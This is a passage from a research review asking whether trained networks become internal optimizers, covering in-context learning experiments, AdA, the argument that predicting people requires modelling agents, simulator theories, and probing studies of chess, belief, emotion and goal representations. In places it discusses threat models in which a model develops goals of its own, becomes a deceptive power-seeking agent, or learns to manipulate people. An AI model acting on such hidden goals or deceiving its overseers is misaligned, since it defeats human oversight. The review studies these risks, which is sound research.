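Wurgaft and colleagues trained transformers on three kinds of task. In the simplest, the network sees a series of coloured balls drawn from one of $M$ training urns and predicts the next colour. The memorizing solution predicts from the stored contents of the urns that the draws most likely came from. The general solution uses only the colour counts in the draws. In all three kinds of task, the networks behaved like a memorizing solution, a general solution, or a mixture of the two.

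Their formula gives the logarithm of the odds in favour of memorizing after $N$ steps of training:

$$\eta(N, M) = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\, \Delta L(M) - C(M).$$

$\Delta L(M)$ is how much memorizing reduces the loss on the training tasks, and $C(M)$ is a penalty for its greater complexity. The researchers estimated complexity by running ordinary file-compression programs on the code and data that each solution needs. A memorizing solution includes all $M$ tasks, so it compresses to a larger file. Early in training, the penalty outweighs the evidence for memorizing, and the network mostly uses the simple general method. That evidence grows with $N$ and eventually outweighs the penalty, unless training stops first.

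Setting $\eta$ to zero gives the time at which memorizing takes over,

$$N^* = \left[\frac{C(M)}{\gamma\,\Delta L(M)}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

If $\gamma = 1$, $\alpha = 0.5$, the penalty is 10 and memorizing saves 0.1, the changeover comes after $100^2$, or 10,000, steps. With more tasks, the penalty rises, and the saving falls because a large collection of tasks resembles the whole range of possible tasks. If the penalty doubles and the saving halves, the changeover comes after 160,000 steps. The trained networks showed this faster-than-proportional delay. With three fitted constants in each setting, the formula predicted their outputs very closely, including in runs not used for fitting.

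This supports the compression argument to some extent, since compressed length, which ignores running time, predicted what the networks did. But the researchers assumed a preference for simplicity instead of deriving it. They also used a simple link between compressed length and what a transformer finds complex, which they call a "crucial limitation". The fitted penalty also weakened as networks got wider. If that trend continued in much larger networks, a preference for short programs would favour general methods less.

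Wurgaft and colleagues dispute what Raventós and colleagues concluded about training above the threshold. In their own urn experiments, networks drifted slowly towards memorizing even when there were many tasks. Networks that seem to have settled permanently on the general method might therefore switch to memorizing too late in training for anyone to observe. Their formula allows the general method to last indefinitely only if the two solutions make nearly identical predictions.

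A derivation by Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, replaces the fitted constants with a calculation. Their data are the urns in another form. A document has one of $D$ hidden topics, and each topic gives every word in a vocabulary of $K$ words a fixed probability. The general solution is the add-one rule: after $t$ words, a word that has appeared $c$ times gets the probability

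$$\frac{c+1}{t+K}.$$

With a vocabulary of four words, a word that appears three times in the first six words gets a probability of $4/10$. The specialized solution stores all the topics and works out which one the document has.

The amount of data needed to learn the add-one rule doesn't depend on the number of topics, because the rule is the same for all of them. Specializing means estimating about $DK$ separate numbers. After training on $n$ words in total, a learner that makes the best possible use of its data still has an excess loss of about

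$$\frac{DK}{2n}$$

compared with one that knows the topics. For 512 topics and 32 words this is 0.005 after 1.6 million words, and twice as many topics need twice as much data. With enough topics, the general rule therefore comes first and lasts for a period that grows with their number. One-layer transformers followed both predictions without any fitted constants. Cagnetta and Christensen conclude that the loss of the general rule is "inevitable" as the data grow, unless something limits the network's parameters or its training. They also think that "memorizing" is a misleading word for what replaces it, since the network stores topics, not documents, and copes perfectly well with new documents on old topics.

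Whether the general method lasts may therefore depend on whether the network has room for the alternative. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found evidence for this in two-layer transformers. Their tasks were Markov chains, random sequences in which the current state determines the probabilities of the next. There were two thresholds:

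- With fewer than about 94 chains, the networks memorized without ever learning the best general method.
- Between about 94 and 7,000, they learned that method and later lost it to memorizing, given enough training.
- Above about 7,000, they appeared to keep it indefinitely.

The researchers roughly doubled the first threshold by slowing down the learning of the general method, and raised it tenfold by giving the network the identity of each chain, which made memorizing faster. The threshold thus seems to depend on a competition between two circuits, in which the one that predicts better early on receives more of the later training. The 7,000 figure is less certain because Gibson and colleagues estimated it by extrapolating how the time until memorizing grew with the number of chains. They attribute it to a limit on how many chains the network can encode and retrieve.

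Other recent work shows the same general pattern. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), the loss on test data rises during training when there are few tasks and falls steadily when there are many. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) compares two kinds of learner and finds that more tasks narrow the performance gap between training tasks and new ones for both. As the gap narrows, one learner becomes less accurate on the training tasks, while the other mainly improves on new ones.

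These results are strong evidence that variety favours general methods, but a general method need not be a search. In the urn and topic experiments it is counting. Gibson and colleagues traced how their networks carried out the general method on Markov chains. The first layer records which state came before each one, and the second finds earlier occurrences of the current state and averages what came next. This circuit, called an induction head, generates no candidates and has no criterion for choosing among them. The memorizing circuit is in some ways more elaborate, because it compresses the whole sequence into a summary of which chain produced it. When the researchers copied this summary from one run into another, the network predicted according to the chain the summary came from.

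### How one layer can take a learning step

Linear regression is more interesting for the question of internal optimizers because people often solve it by optimization, using gradient descent to reduce the squared error on the examples. A single transformer layer can do the same. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) give a construction in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* that extends one from their earlier work.

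An attention layer produces three lists of numbers at each position, called a query, a key and a value. It scores how well the query at the current position matches the key at each earlier position, and uses these scores to weight a sum of the earlier values. Standard attention first turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The construction uses *linear* attention, which skips this step and multiplies each value directly by its score.

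Now take two examples, $x = 1$ with $y = 2$ and $x = 2$ with $y = 4$, and ask for the output at $x = 3$. The model is $y = wx$, starting from $w = 0$, and the squared-error loss is

$$L(w) = \tfrac12 (2 - w)^2 + \tfrac12 (4 - 2w)^2.$$

The slope of the loss at $w = 0$ is $-(1\cdot 2 + 2\cdot 4) = -10$. One step of gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 raises $w$ to 1, so the prediction at $x = 3$ is 3.

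For the attention layer, let the keys be the example inputs (1 and 2), the values be the example outputs (2 and 4), and the query be 3. The matches are $1 \cdot 3 = 3$ and $2 \cdot 3 = 6$. The layer adds up $2 \cdot 3 + 4 \cdot 6 = 30$ and multiplies by 0.1, which also gives 3. The two calculations always agree, because both come to

$$\eta \sum_i y_i\,(x_i \cdot x_{\text{query}}),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The layer has changed none of its weights. The improved model exists only in its activations, while it processes this input.

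The right answer is 6, so one step isn't enough. Further steps of the same size would raise $w$ to 1.5 and then 1.75, giving predictions of 4.5 and 5.25. A step size of 0.2 would take $w$ to exactly 2 in one step, because 0.2 is one divided by the sum of the squared inputs, $1^2 + 2^2 = 5$. When each example has several inputs, the equivalent of dividing by this sum is multiplying by the inverse of a matrix computed from all the inputs, which is called preconditioning. Von Oswald and colleagues show that a stack of linear attention layers can approximate this inverse a little more closely with every layer, after which a single gradient step nearly solves the problem.

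A construction shows only that suitable weights exist. To see what training produces, the researchers trained transformers to predict the next observation in a sequence, where each observation came from applying a hidden rule to the previous one and adding some noise. They drew a new rule for every sequence, so there was no fixed set of tasks to memorize. Both the weights and the errors of single linear layers showed that they had learned the one-step gradient descent algorithm almost exactly. In deeper linear networks, the 3,200 numbers in each attention head could be replaced by a formula with 16 numbers, with almost no loss of performance.

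Standard transformers seemed to do something similar. Their first layer joined each observation to the one before it, which turned the sequence into a list of examples. After training, probes could read both the next observation and the preconditioned inputs from the activations, with increasing accuracy at successive layers. The prediction errors of networks with three and seven layers closely matched those of the researchers' algorithm after three and seven steps. The researchers had tuned the algorithm for the best performance, not to imitate the networks, so the match is stronger evidence than if they had fitted it to the networks. The evidence is still indirect, because different algorithms can have the same error and a probe can find information that the network doesn't use.

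### What the theorems and language models add

Ahn and colleagues (2023) prove part of this picture for simplified transformers in *Transformers Learn to Implement Preconditioned Gradient Descent for In-Context Learning*. They show that for one layer of linear attention trained on random regression problems, the weights with the lowest training loss carry out one step of preconditioned gradient descent. For several layers, they prove only that some points where the training loss is flat correspond to several such steps, and training need not reach those points.

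*On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) studies the training process. If the data satisfy a certain condition, training produces a network that takes one gradient step on the squared error of the examples in its input. Without this condition, the trained network generally does not perform ordinary gradient descent on that error. The network recovers the true distribution of the data only under a stronger condition.

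Ordinary gradient descent is probably the wrong description of what deeper networks do. Deqing Fu and colleagues (2023) compared the successive layers of transformers trained on linear regression with the steps of several algorithms. The layers matched a version of Newton's method, which uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope and needs far fewer steps than gradient descent. The preconditioning that von Oswald and colleagues found has much the same effect. In both accounts, the layers improve a solution step by step, but the procedure differs.

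It is much less clear that language models learn this way. Lingfeng Shen and colleagues (2023) objected that the evidence came from hand-built weights or from networks trained specifically on regression-like problems. They compared putting examples in the prompt of LLaMA-7B, a language model with ordinary training, with running gradient descent on the same examples. The two changed the model's outputs in different ways. The order of the examples also matters in a prompt, but not in a gradient step on all the examples at once.

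This counts against the claim that in-context learning in language models is equivalent to training the model on its prompt. A language model could still run a smaller optimization internally, over a model with far fewer parameters, which is what the regression experiments found. But there is no comparable evidence that language models do this, and much of a prompt's effect could come from the model recognizing a familiar task, as in the memorizing circuits that Gibson and colleagues traced.

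### Is this an internal optimizer?

Von Oswald and colleagues call the mechanism a "mesa-optimizer" and present it as a toy model of the idea in the 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues. They add that more work is needed outside their controlled setting. Whether the mechanism fits the 2019 definition depends on how strictly one reads "search" and "explicitly represented".

A network that takes one gradient step from a fixed starting point is hard to count as an internal optimizer. It applies a formula to the examples, much as Demski's missile computes a course from a model of its target, and never compares one solution with another. A network that takes many steps is easier to count as one, because it repeatedly improves a single candidate, as gradient descent does, and gradient descent is the standard example of a base optimizer. But the preconditioned version uses most of its layers to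 compute an inverse matrix, which looks more like solving an equation than searching. No part of the network has to compute the squared error either, since the objective is implicit in how the layers change the solution.

The more important difference is that the objective measures only how well a rule fits the numbers in the input. The network looks for such a rule and uses it to predict the next number. Squared error on past examples gives it no reason to prefer one state of the world to another, and it has no actions to choose between. In terms of the four claims, it models the process that generates its data, arguably searches for that model's parameters, and has a stable criterion across inputs, but the criterion guides only its predictions.

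One result from von Oswald and colleagues is a small, harmless case of an internal objective that stops matching the task. They took transformers trained on continuous sequences and gave them ordinary regression examples in the order $x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2$, and so on. In training, every item had led to the next, so the first layer joined each item to its predecessor. In the new arrangement, it correctly joined $y_1$ to $x_1$, but it also joined $x_2$ to $y_1$, which are unrelated. The later layers then fitted a rule to both the real and the false pairs. With a few examples in the input, predictions briefly got worse before they improved. The researchers reduced the problem by putting a marker between examples and training only the marker, not the network's weights.

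The network was still competently minimizing the error on a set of examples, but it had assembled the wrong set. The maze agent that heads for red furniture instead of a blue door makes much the same mistake. When the objective is squared error, the mistake only leads to a bad prediction. A similar mistake could do more harm in an agent that learns from its inputs how to get rewards.

### Agents that learn across many environments

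Reinforcement learning can test the argument from variety more directly, because the network has to act. In Procgen, a collection of 16 video games that OpenAI released in 2019, a program generates the levels, so researchers can train an agent on a chosen number of levels and test it on new ones. Agents trained on few levels did well on those and much worse on new ones. In some games, agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to do equally well on new ones. Past a certain point, adding levels often improved performance on the training levels too.

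In that last result, practice on some tasks again helped with others, as in the parity experiment by Michaud and colleagues. Levels of the same game have much in common, so success on new levels is weak evidence of search. An agent that has learned to jump at gaps can cross gaps in new levels without comparing possible moves.

DeepMind's 2023 agent AdA trained on a vast collection of generated tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world. Many tasks had hidden rules about what happens when objects touch, so the agent had to adapt while playing. It had several attempts at each task and kept its memory between them. After training, with its weights fixed, it tried things out in the first attempts at a new task and then used what had worked. On hand-designed tasks, it improved about as quickly as human players did.

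AdA adapted better with a larger network, a longer memory and a richer collection of training tasks. Capacity and variety each increased the benefit of the other, whereas in the regression experiments a larger network needed more tasks before it stopped memorizing. The difference probably arose because AdA had far too many training tasks for any of the networks to store, so extra capacity could only improve their general methods. If so, the results of Raventós and colleagues matter most where developers train large networks repeatedly on a limited set of tasks.

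AdA comes closer to the definition of an internal optimizer than a network that fits regression examples, since it tries alternatives and chooses by their results. But it can do this by acting and remembering what happened, without simulating the alternatives first. In Demski's terms, this is control, and learned habits such as "try an untested pair of objects" and "repeat what earned a reward" might be enough to produce it. AdA also received each task's goal as part of its input, so its ability to adapt is not evidence that it kept a goal from one task to the next.

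## The argument that predicting people requires modelling agents

The networks in the regression experiments predicted numbers that had no purpose behind them, whereas language models predict text, most of which people wrote for a purpose, such as winning an argument or selling a bicycle. Hubinger and colleagues extend their argument about human modelling to many tasks that aren't explicitly about people, because a model of people gives a network a good first guess at any data that people produced.

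The argument has four premises:

1. People produce most text, and many of the actions that networks learn to predict, in pursuit of goals.
2. The best predictions of what people will write or do use their beliefs and aims.
3. Working out what someone with particular beliefs and aims will do involves optimization, because that person is choosing among options.
4. A network that can do this for a person it is predicting can use the same machinery to choose its own outputs.

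### Reuse and imitation

When this part of the paper appeared on the Alignment Forum, a commenter complained that it ran two arguments together.

One argument is that to predict somebody who plans, a network needs a procedure that takes a goal and returns a good way of reaching it, and the network could then apply that procedure to some other goal. Conventional chess engines already use the same code to find their own moves and their opponent's best replies. The argument applies to any network that has to deal with people, whatever its training objective. Another commenter extended it to any system that has to do well among other optimizing systems, human or not.

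The other argument is about imitation. Hubinger and colleagues wrote that predicting people might require a process like human judgement, "complete with internal motives for making one decision over another". On this view, the whole network becomes a human-like reasoner, because that is a good way to produce a human-like reasoner's outputs, rather than consulting a model of a person and then deciding what to output. This argument applies only if the training objective rewards matching people. One participant in the discussion conceded that most objectives probably don't. The participant called the argument speculative, but thought it more plausible for distinctly human tasks, such as writing fiction or judging criminal cases.

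Reuse would give a network a search that works for any goal, but doesn't explain where the network would get a goal of its own. Imitating people would give it both the search and a goal copied from them.

### Inferring who is writing

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, gives the most careful statement of the first two premises. It uses a standard philosophical model in which people have beliefs $B$ about the world and desires $D$ about how it should be. From these they form an intention $I$ to communicate something, which leads to an utterance $U$. The probability of a piece of text is then

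$$p(U) = \sum_{B,D,I} p(U \mid I)\; p(I \mid B, D)\; p(B, D).$$

A language model receives only $U$. Andreas claims that current models sometimes infer rough, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions behind a text, and that these representations influence the models' predictions much as people's states of mind influence what they say.

A toy encyclopedia shows why inferring beliefs would help with prediction. One third of its authors believe the statements on list A, one third believe those on list B, and the rest believe both lists, even though some of the statements contradict each other. Each article consists of ten statements by a single author. Suppose that the lists are equally long and don't overlap, and that an article opens with five statements from list A. An author who believes both lists is 32 times less likely to write that opening than one who believes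 only A, so the probability that the author believes only A is 32/33, or about 97 per cent. The next statement then has about a 98.5 per cent chance of coming from list A, whereas a predictor that ignored authorship would put the chance at 50 per cent.

Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 such articles without author labels. A linear probe on the network's activations partway through an article identified the type of author with 98 per cent accuracy. When Andreas started the network from the average state for A-believers, 89 per cent of what it generated was consistent with an A-believer.

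So a network can learn to track beliefs just because this improves its predictions. But this required no search, since the network only had to judge which of three kinds of author fitted the text so far, much as the memorizing estimator weighs its stored regression tasks. Andreas doesn't regard the network as an agent, because it has no consistent view of the toy world from one article to the next.

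Some real text comes from automated processes, and Andreas acknowledges that some has no particular communicative intention behind it. Knowing a writer's state of mind is also not enough to predict text well. *Conditioning Predictive Models*, by Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), points out that what people write depends heavily on their surroundings, so a capable model has to represent the world around the writer, probably in less detail further from the writer. *When Is Next-Token Prediction Useful?* (2026) similarly lists facts, events and social context, alongside intentions, goals and beliefs, as things that shape language but may not appear in the preceding words.

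Much of the training loss also comes from details such as synonyms and formatting, which have little to do with anyone's plans. If only one token in a thousand depended on working out a plan, and doing so lowered the loss on that token by 5, the average loss would fall by 0.005. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues expect models to master the easy details first, then use more of their capacity for harder matters as training continues. The pressure to model plans would then be weak at first and grow as models improve.

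### Predicting a strong player's move

A chess example illustrates what search adds to prediction. Suppose a network has to predict White's next move in a recorded game between strong players. White has a rook on d1, a knight on b3, and a king on g1 behind pawns on f2, g2 and h2. Black has a rook on e8, an undefended knight on d5, and a king on g8 behind pawns on f7, g7 and h7. White's rook can take the knight, but Black's rook would then give checkmate on e1, because White's pawns block the king's escape. A strong player might first move a pawn to h3 to make an escape square, and that is the move in the record.

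The position never occurred in training. Here is how three kinds of predictor might handle it, with invented probabilities for the last two:

| Predictor | What it does | Probability of h3 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | Has no entry, so it treats all 23 legal moves alike | 4.3% | 3.14 |
| A few heuristics | Applies "take undefended pieces" and expects the capture | 5% | 3.00 |
| Search plus knowledge of players | Tries the capture, finds the checkmate and favours safe moves | 40% | 0.92 |

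The predictor that searches does best here, but adding the heuristic "keep a rook on the back rank while the king has no escape" would have been enough. Search has a clear advantage only when the right move depends on a sequence that no stored pattern covers. This report later discusses experiments on what chess networks actually do.

Even the predictor that searches can't just output the best move it finds, because several safe moves remain and predicting which one a player will choose requires knowing what players like to do. Perhaps 60 per cent of beginners with ten seconds left would take the knight. If White were such a player, the best predictor would give 60 per cent probability to a move that its own search had rejected. The search result is evidence about what the player will do, but the strength of that evidence depends on the player.

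### Does predicting an optimizer take optimization?

The third premise is the easiest to doubt, because a predictor doesn't have to repeat the process that produced its data. It could learn to map problems directly to answers (amortized optimization), even if each answer originally took somebody hours of search. Where people act from habit, a predictor needs to know only the habit, not what they would choose after careful thought.

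Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues nevertheless accept the premise for very capable models. They list nine things a language model might be internally, from a loose collection of heuristics to a deceptive agent seeking power. They rule out the loose collection of heuristics because "predicting agents like humans should require some degree of optimization". They offer little argument for this, but they consider only models that can do other cognitive tasks at a human level or above. Such models would presumably encounter many situations they had no stored response for.

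Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, gives a stronger reason to expect some search. (Yudkowsky uses "GPT" for text predictors generally.) Suppose a web page lists products of two primes, each with its factors after it, such as 8,633 followed by 89 and 97. The writer could choose the primes first and multiply them, which is easy. A predictor reads the product first and has to find the factors, for instance by trying candidates one by one. Yudkowsky doesn't expect language models to manage this for large primes. The example shows that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it, and may require a search that the writer never ran.

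This is good support for the claim that prediction can reward search, but it has little to do with modelling people. The search is for numbers that divide 8,633, and finding them needn't be anybody's goal. A network could learn to do this search without representing the writer.

Yudkowsky also points out that much of the text on the internet is the product of long thought. Someone may take an hour to write a rap battle, but a language model has to predict each word in a single forward pass. Heuristics alone would have to be extraordinarily good to do this well. In the online dialogue *Goal oriented cognition in "a single forward pass"*, dxu raises the similar question of whether a model trained on human text would have to reach human-level intelligence internally before its output could mirror what people write. The other participant, habryka, expects such a model to develop many vastly superhuman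 abilities, but notes that people learn from feedback on long stretches of work to avoid whatever throws them off track, while a language model may go wrong at the same point every time.

The more thought went into a text, the more search would help a predictor, but the harder that search is to carry out. Standard planning algorithms explore many branches and can run for as long as necessary. Andreas argues that networks with a fixed number of layers can't in general approximate these algorithms, a limit discussed under the argument from depth. If a text took a week of thought, a network may simply predict it badly. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post accepted that little can be inferred from the best possible loss on a task about the loss that any particular system will reach.

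Text also reveals the results of thought as it goes along. The key idea of a proof may be very hard to predict before it appears, but many of the later lines follow from it by routine steps. A network can predict those lines without being able to find the idea.

### Simulators and predictors

Whether a network that models people is itself an agent depends partly on whether "the network" means the trained model or the characters in the text it generates. In 2022 the pseudonymous writer janus proposed treating language models as *simulators*. On this view, the trained network is like the laws of physics, and the characters, which janus calls *simulacra*, are like the things that obey those laws. The laws of physics have no goals, even though they govern the behaviour of animals that do. Similarly, a character in a generated story can plan and scheme while the network has no preference about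 the outcome.

*Taming Simulators* (Bereska and Gavves, 2023) states two hypotheses behind this view. The simulator hypothesis is that a text predictor, if optimized strongly enough, will simulate the processes that produced the text, which may include human thought. The prediction orthogonality hypothesis, taken from janus, is that a predictor can simulate agents with any goals and any degree of skill, though janus adds that the predictor's own abilities limit that skill. In an adventure story, for example, a good prediction may introduce an enemy whose goals conflict with the hero's.

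Yudkowsky argues that predicting a person is a different and harder task than being one, and he rejects the idea that language models are simulators or imitators. People make mistakes when they write, and a model has to predict those mistakes, which takes a different ability from making them. He compares the model to an actress who knows a person well enough to guess which errors they will make and act them out, without necessarily being as error-prone herself. He would therefore be surprised if language models ended up thinking the way people do.

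If that is right, it weakens the imitation argument, which depends on the network becoming a human-like reasoner. It does little to weaken the reuse argument, because a system that could work out people's thoughts from the outside would need powerful methods of inference that might be useful for other purposes.

Other commenters on Yudkowsky's post objected that it infers what language models *are* from what training rewards. The Astral Codex Ten essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes the same distinction, and argues that people are also, in a sense, predictors of their next sensory inputs. The objection applies equally to the simulator hypothesis, because a model could achieve low loss by simulating a person step by step, by reasoning about that person from the outside, or by using a learned shortcut.

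Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues take a third position, treating language models as predictors of the world. They compare the process that collects the training text to a camera. The state of the world affects what text appears on the internet, developers gather and filter that text, and the model predicts what this "camera" will show next. They also assume that each output of a pure predictor is its best prediction at that point, even if a different output would make later ones easier to predict.

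They still expect a competent predictor to be an internal optimizer "in some capacity", for a reason that doesn't depend on modelling people. To predict what will appear on the Alignment Forum tomorrow, a model can't represent the whole world in detail, so it has to allocate its limited computation selectively, which they think will probably require some planning. This planning would serve the network's own predictions rather than reproduce someone else's choices, so it would be a clearer case of internal optimization than the search in the chess predictor. But a network might also allocate its computation by fixed rules. The attention step in a transformer already weights earlier positions using a formula, without comparing alternative allocations.

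### From modelling a goal to having one

The fourth premise moves from a network that predicts other agents to a network that is itself an agent. A forum commenter objected in 2019 that such a network would only *contain* an optimizer, since something else in the network decides how to use it. The reply was that if the optimization machinery is entirely internal, the network can learn to use it for prediction, for its own choices or for both. The reply shows that this reuse is possible, but not that training favours it.

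Training a network purely to predict gives it little incentive to pursue goals of its own. As janus points out, a language model in pre-training never produces text whose consequences affect its loss. Someone else has already written the next token, so the network's output cannot change it. If the network used its planning machinery to bring something about, this would not lower its loss, and would raise it whenever its predictions became less accurate as a result.

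Another problem for the imitation argument is that people want different things. Suppose every game in the training data is between strong players trying to win. A network that chose winning moves would predict these games well. Now add games in which parents let their children win. A network with a fixed goal of winning would predict the parents' moves badly, and training would correct it. Text from the internet records people with opposing goals, often in the same conversation. Training on such text should favour machinery that takes a goal as input over a network with one human goal built in, much as varied tasks favoured general methods in the regression experiments. The imitation argument is therefore most plausible for networks that learn from one person, or from people who all want the same thing.

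The reuse argument is about machinery that accepts any goal, and further training could give it one. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues expect pre-trained language models to have what they need for long-term planning, because the models have to predict people, who plan for the long term. By default, the models would use this only to predict. But developers usually train them further with reinforcement learning, for instance by rewarding answers that people rate as helpful. At first, this might only make the model predict what a very helpful person would write. Gradient descent might then strip away most of the model of that person and keep the core optimization process, which would now choose the language model's own outputs.

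Alternatively, reinforcement learning may only change which kind of text the model predicts, leaving it a predictor. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues find this plausible but uncertain. They suggest making it more likely by mixing ordinary prediction into the later training, or by penalizing the model for moving too far from its original predictions. A model that still has to predict everybody can't keep only one helpful person's planning. The question has become more pressing as developers have used more reinforcement learning. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post wrote that by 2024 it was already academic to ask what a model trained only on human text could do. The next section covers experiments on trained predictors and the idea that AI assistants are characters the models have learned to play.

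In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant argue that systems that model people are more likely to produce agent-like subsystems, though they think the added likelihood is small. Predicting someone who reasons about consequences can turn into a search over many possible predictors, some of which reason about consequences themselves. Kumar and Garrabrant give more space to other dangers of modelling people, such as a system that learns what people approve of instead of what is good for them, or one that understands people well enough to manipulate them.

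Kumar and Garrabrant recommend more work on AI systems that don't model people. They expect an AI trained in a computer-generated virtual world to be much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video. Such a world would still contain some information about people, since puzzles reflect their designers and a transit system has to suit its passengers. The recommendation conflicts with the argument from variety, because a generated world varied enough to teach general skills, like the one AdA was trained in, may encourage internal search even if the AI doesn't model people.

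## What networks trained to predict people and other agents learn

The human-modelling argument has several steps, which experiments can test separately. A network that learns from the behaviour of people or other agents might represent facts about them, such as their skill, and use those facts to predict. It might also run a procedure like the one the agents use, and apply it to problems that nobody in its data faced. There is less evidence for the later steps than for the earlier ones.

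### Skill in a chess model

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two small transformers on 16 million games from the website Lichess. The networks received the games in ordinary chess notation, without a board or the rules, and learned to predict the next character. The larger one, with 16 layers and 50 million weights, made legal moves 99.8 per cent of the time and won 64 per cent of its games against the weakest setting of the chess engine Stockfish. All 100 games in a random sample had departed from the training data by the tenth turn, so the network wasn't replaying games from memory.

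A linear probe could read the contents of each square from the network's activations with 99.6 per cent accuracy, against 74.7 per cent for a network with random weights. Karvonen then tested whether a probe could recover the players' strength, which the board does not show. Using activations between turns 25 and 35, the probe distinguished players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5 per cent accuracy on the trained network and 69.3 per cent on the random one. Some information about strength was therefore easy to recover without training, but training clearly made it more accessible. Estimating the rating itself was harder, and the average error fell only from 215 points with the random network to 150 with the trained one.

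Karvonen also changed these representations. Erasing a piece from the network's internal board made 92 per cent of its next moves legal on the board without that piece, compared with about 41 per cent without the edit. In normal games, adding a vector for high skill raised the win rate only from 69.6 to 72.3 per cent, but subtracting it cut the win rate to 11.9 per cent. Adding the vector helped most in games that began with 20 random moves, where it raised the win rate from 16.7 to 43.2 per cent.

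A likely explanation is that random opening moves look like those of weak players, so the network predicts more weak moves. Stronger moves would be less accurate predictions, as with the chess predictor that predicts a beginner will take the knight. Karvonen suspects that the network computes plausible moves and estimates the player's skill in parallel, and that the skill estimate affects the choice of move in the last layers, where the skill probe was most accurate. The plausible moves could come from heuristics, though, and the experiment did not test whether the network searches.

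### Beliefs and emotions in language models

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) studied how language models answer questions about what characters in a story believe. In a typical story, Bob fills one container with beer and Carla fills another with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The model should answer "coffee" when asked what Carla believes is in her container, and "unknown" when asked what Bob believes is in it.

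To solve this, the models label each character, container and drink by its order of appearance. At the word "coffee", the activations hold the labels for Carla and her container, together with the label "second drink". When a question names Carla and her container, an attention step matches their labels to that position and retrieves "second drink". Another attention step uses this label to retrieve the word "coffee".

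To test this account, the researchers ran a Llama model with 70 billion weights on another story, with the characters in reverse order and new drinks, where the right answer was "tea", the first drink. They then copied activations from the end of that run into the original one. Copying from layers after the 56th changed the answer to "tea", because those activations already contained the word itself. But copying from layers 34 to 52 changed it to "beer", which was the right answer in neither story. The copied activations evidently represented "the first drink", which was beer in the original story. It's hard to see how superficial word associations would produce this result.

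If the story adds that one character can watch the other, a further label lets the model retrieve what the observed character did and update the observer's beliefs. The main experiments used 80 very simple stories whose questions the model had answered correctly, but Prakash and colleagues found the same mechanism on a separate set of stories. They also found it in a Llama model with 405 billion weights and in a smaller Qwen model. This is good evidence that large language models represent beliefs and use them. But the mechanism only retrieves stored information; it doesn't predict what Carla will do based on her beliefs.

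A writer's emotions also help predict the text, since a frustrated customer writes differently from a satisfied one. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters who felt one of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over its stories and subtracted the average across all emotions. The resulting vectors responded to meaning, not just to emotional words. For example, when a user reported taking Tylenol for back pain, the emotion activations changed as the dose rose from safe to dangerous, although almost every word stayed the same.

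These vectors represent whichever emotion matters for the words coming next, rather than following one character's mood through a text. The model can use earlier positions to recover how a particular character felt.

### Goals inferred from behaviour

Evidence about goals comes from much smaller networks. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) trained networks from scratch on records of expert agents moving around walls to reach coloured locations in a given order. Some agents moved on a grid, and others controlled the joints of a simulated four-legged robot called the "ant". The records contained observations and actions, but not rewards or the location an agent was heading for. The networks learned to predict the next action and the next observation.

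In the grid world, linear probes could decode the agent's current subgoal from the network's activations, and their confidence rose as the agent's movements revealed more about it. So a network trained only to predict one step at a time can still infer a goal that lasts for many steps.

The researchers then tried to set the subgoal themselves. They froze the network's weights and, for each subgoal $g$, trained a small matrix $U^{(g)}$ that changes the activations $e$ at one layer:

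$$e \leftarrow e + U^{(g)} e.$$

When the researchers switched on the matrix for a location, the network produced actions that led there. They got it to complete longer tasks than any in its training, with the subgoals in new orders, by switching between matrices. Switching matrices worked best near the middle of the network, which suggests that the later layers turn a subgoal into individual movements.

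This is close to what the reuse argument requires. The network seems to have learned, from prediction alone, a mechanism that turns a subgoal into a long series of suitable actions. But some of the competence may have come from the matrices, because they were trained on subgoal labels and records of more skilful behaviour. The mechanism could also be a set of navigation habits that doesn't involve comparing routes.

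In a further experiment, Kobayashi and colleagues added a second network that learned, without subgoal labels, to generate such matrices and to decide when to switch between them. Reinforcement learning applied to this controller solved tasks with rare rewards on which ordinary reinforcement learning failed. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues had worried about a similar sequence, in which training on prediction builds the machinery for pursuing goals and later training supplies a goal. But here the researchers added the part that learned which subgoals to pursue, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training would build such a part inside the network.

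A network doesn't always need to reproduce an agent's deliberation to predict its behavior, even when the agent has a goal. In *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026), a transformer predicts the steps of walkers heading for a target within a limited time. The best prediction depends only on the walker's position relative to the target and the time left, so a formula is enough to compute it. The network's first attention block extracts these quantities, and later layers convert them into probabilities for the next step.

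### Predicting an agent that is learning

Algorithm Distillation is the closest thing to a direct test of the human-modelling argument. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, used a standard reinforcement learning algorithm to train a separate agent on each of many tasks. They saved each agent's complete history, from its first poor attempts to its final competence, and trained a transformer to predict each action from what came before it, including rewards. The loss is the same as in next-token prediction, with actions in place of words.

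When a network is trained to predict agents that improve over time, accurate prediction requires anticipating their next improvement. The network could do this by learning the improvement procedure itself. Researchers can test this by fixing the network's weights, letting it choose actions on a new task, and seeing whether it gets better. They can't test networks trained on human text as cleanly, because nobody knows exactly what procedure the writers followed.

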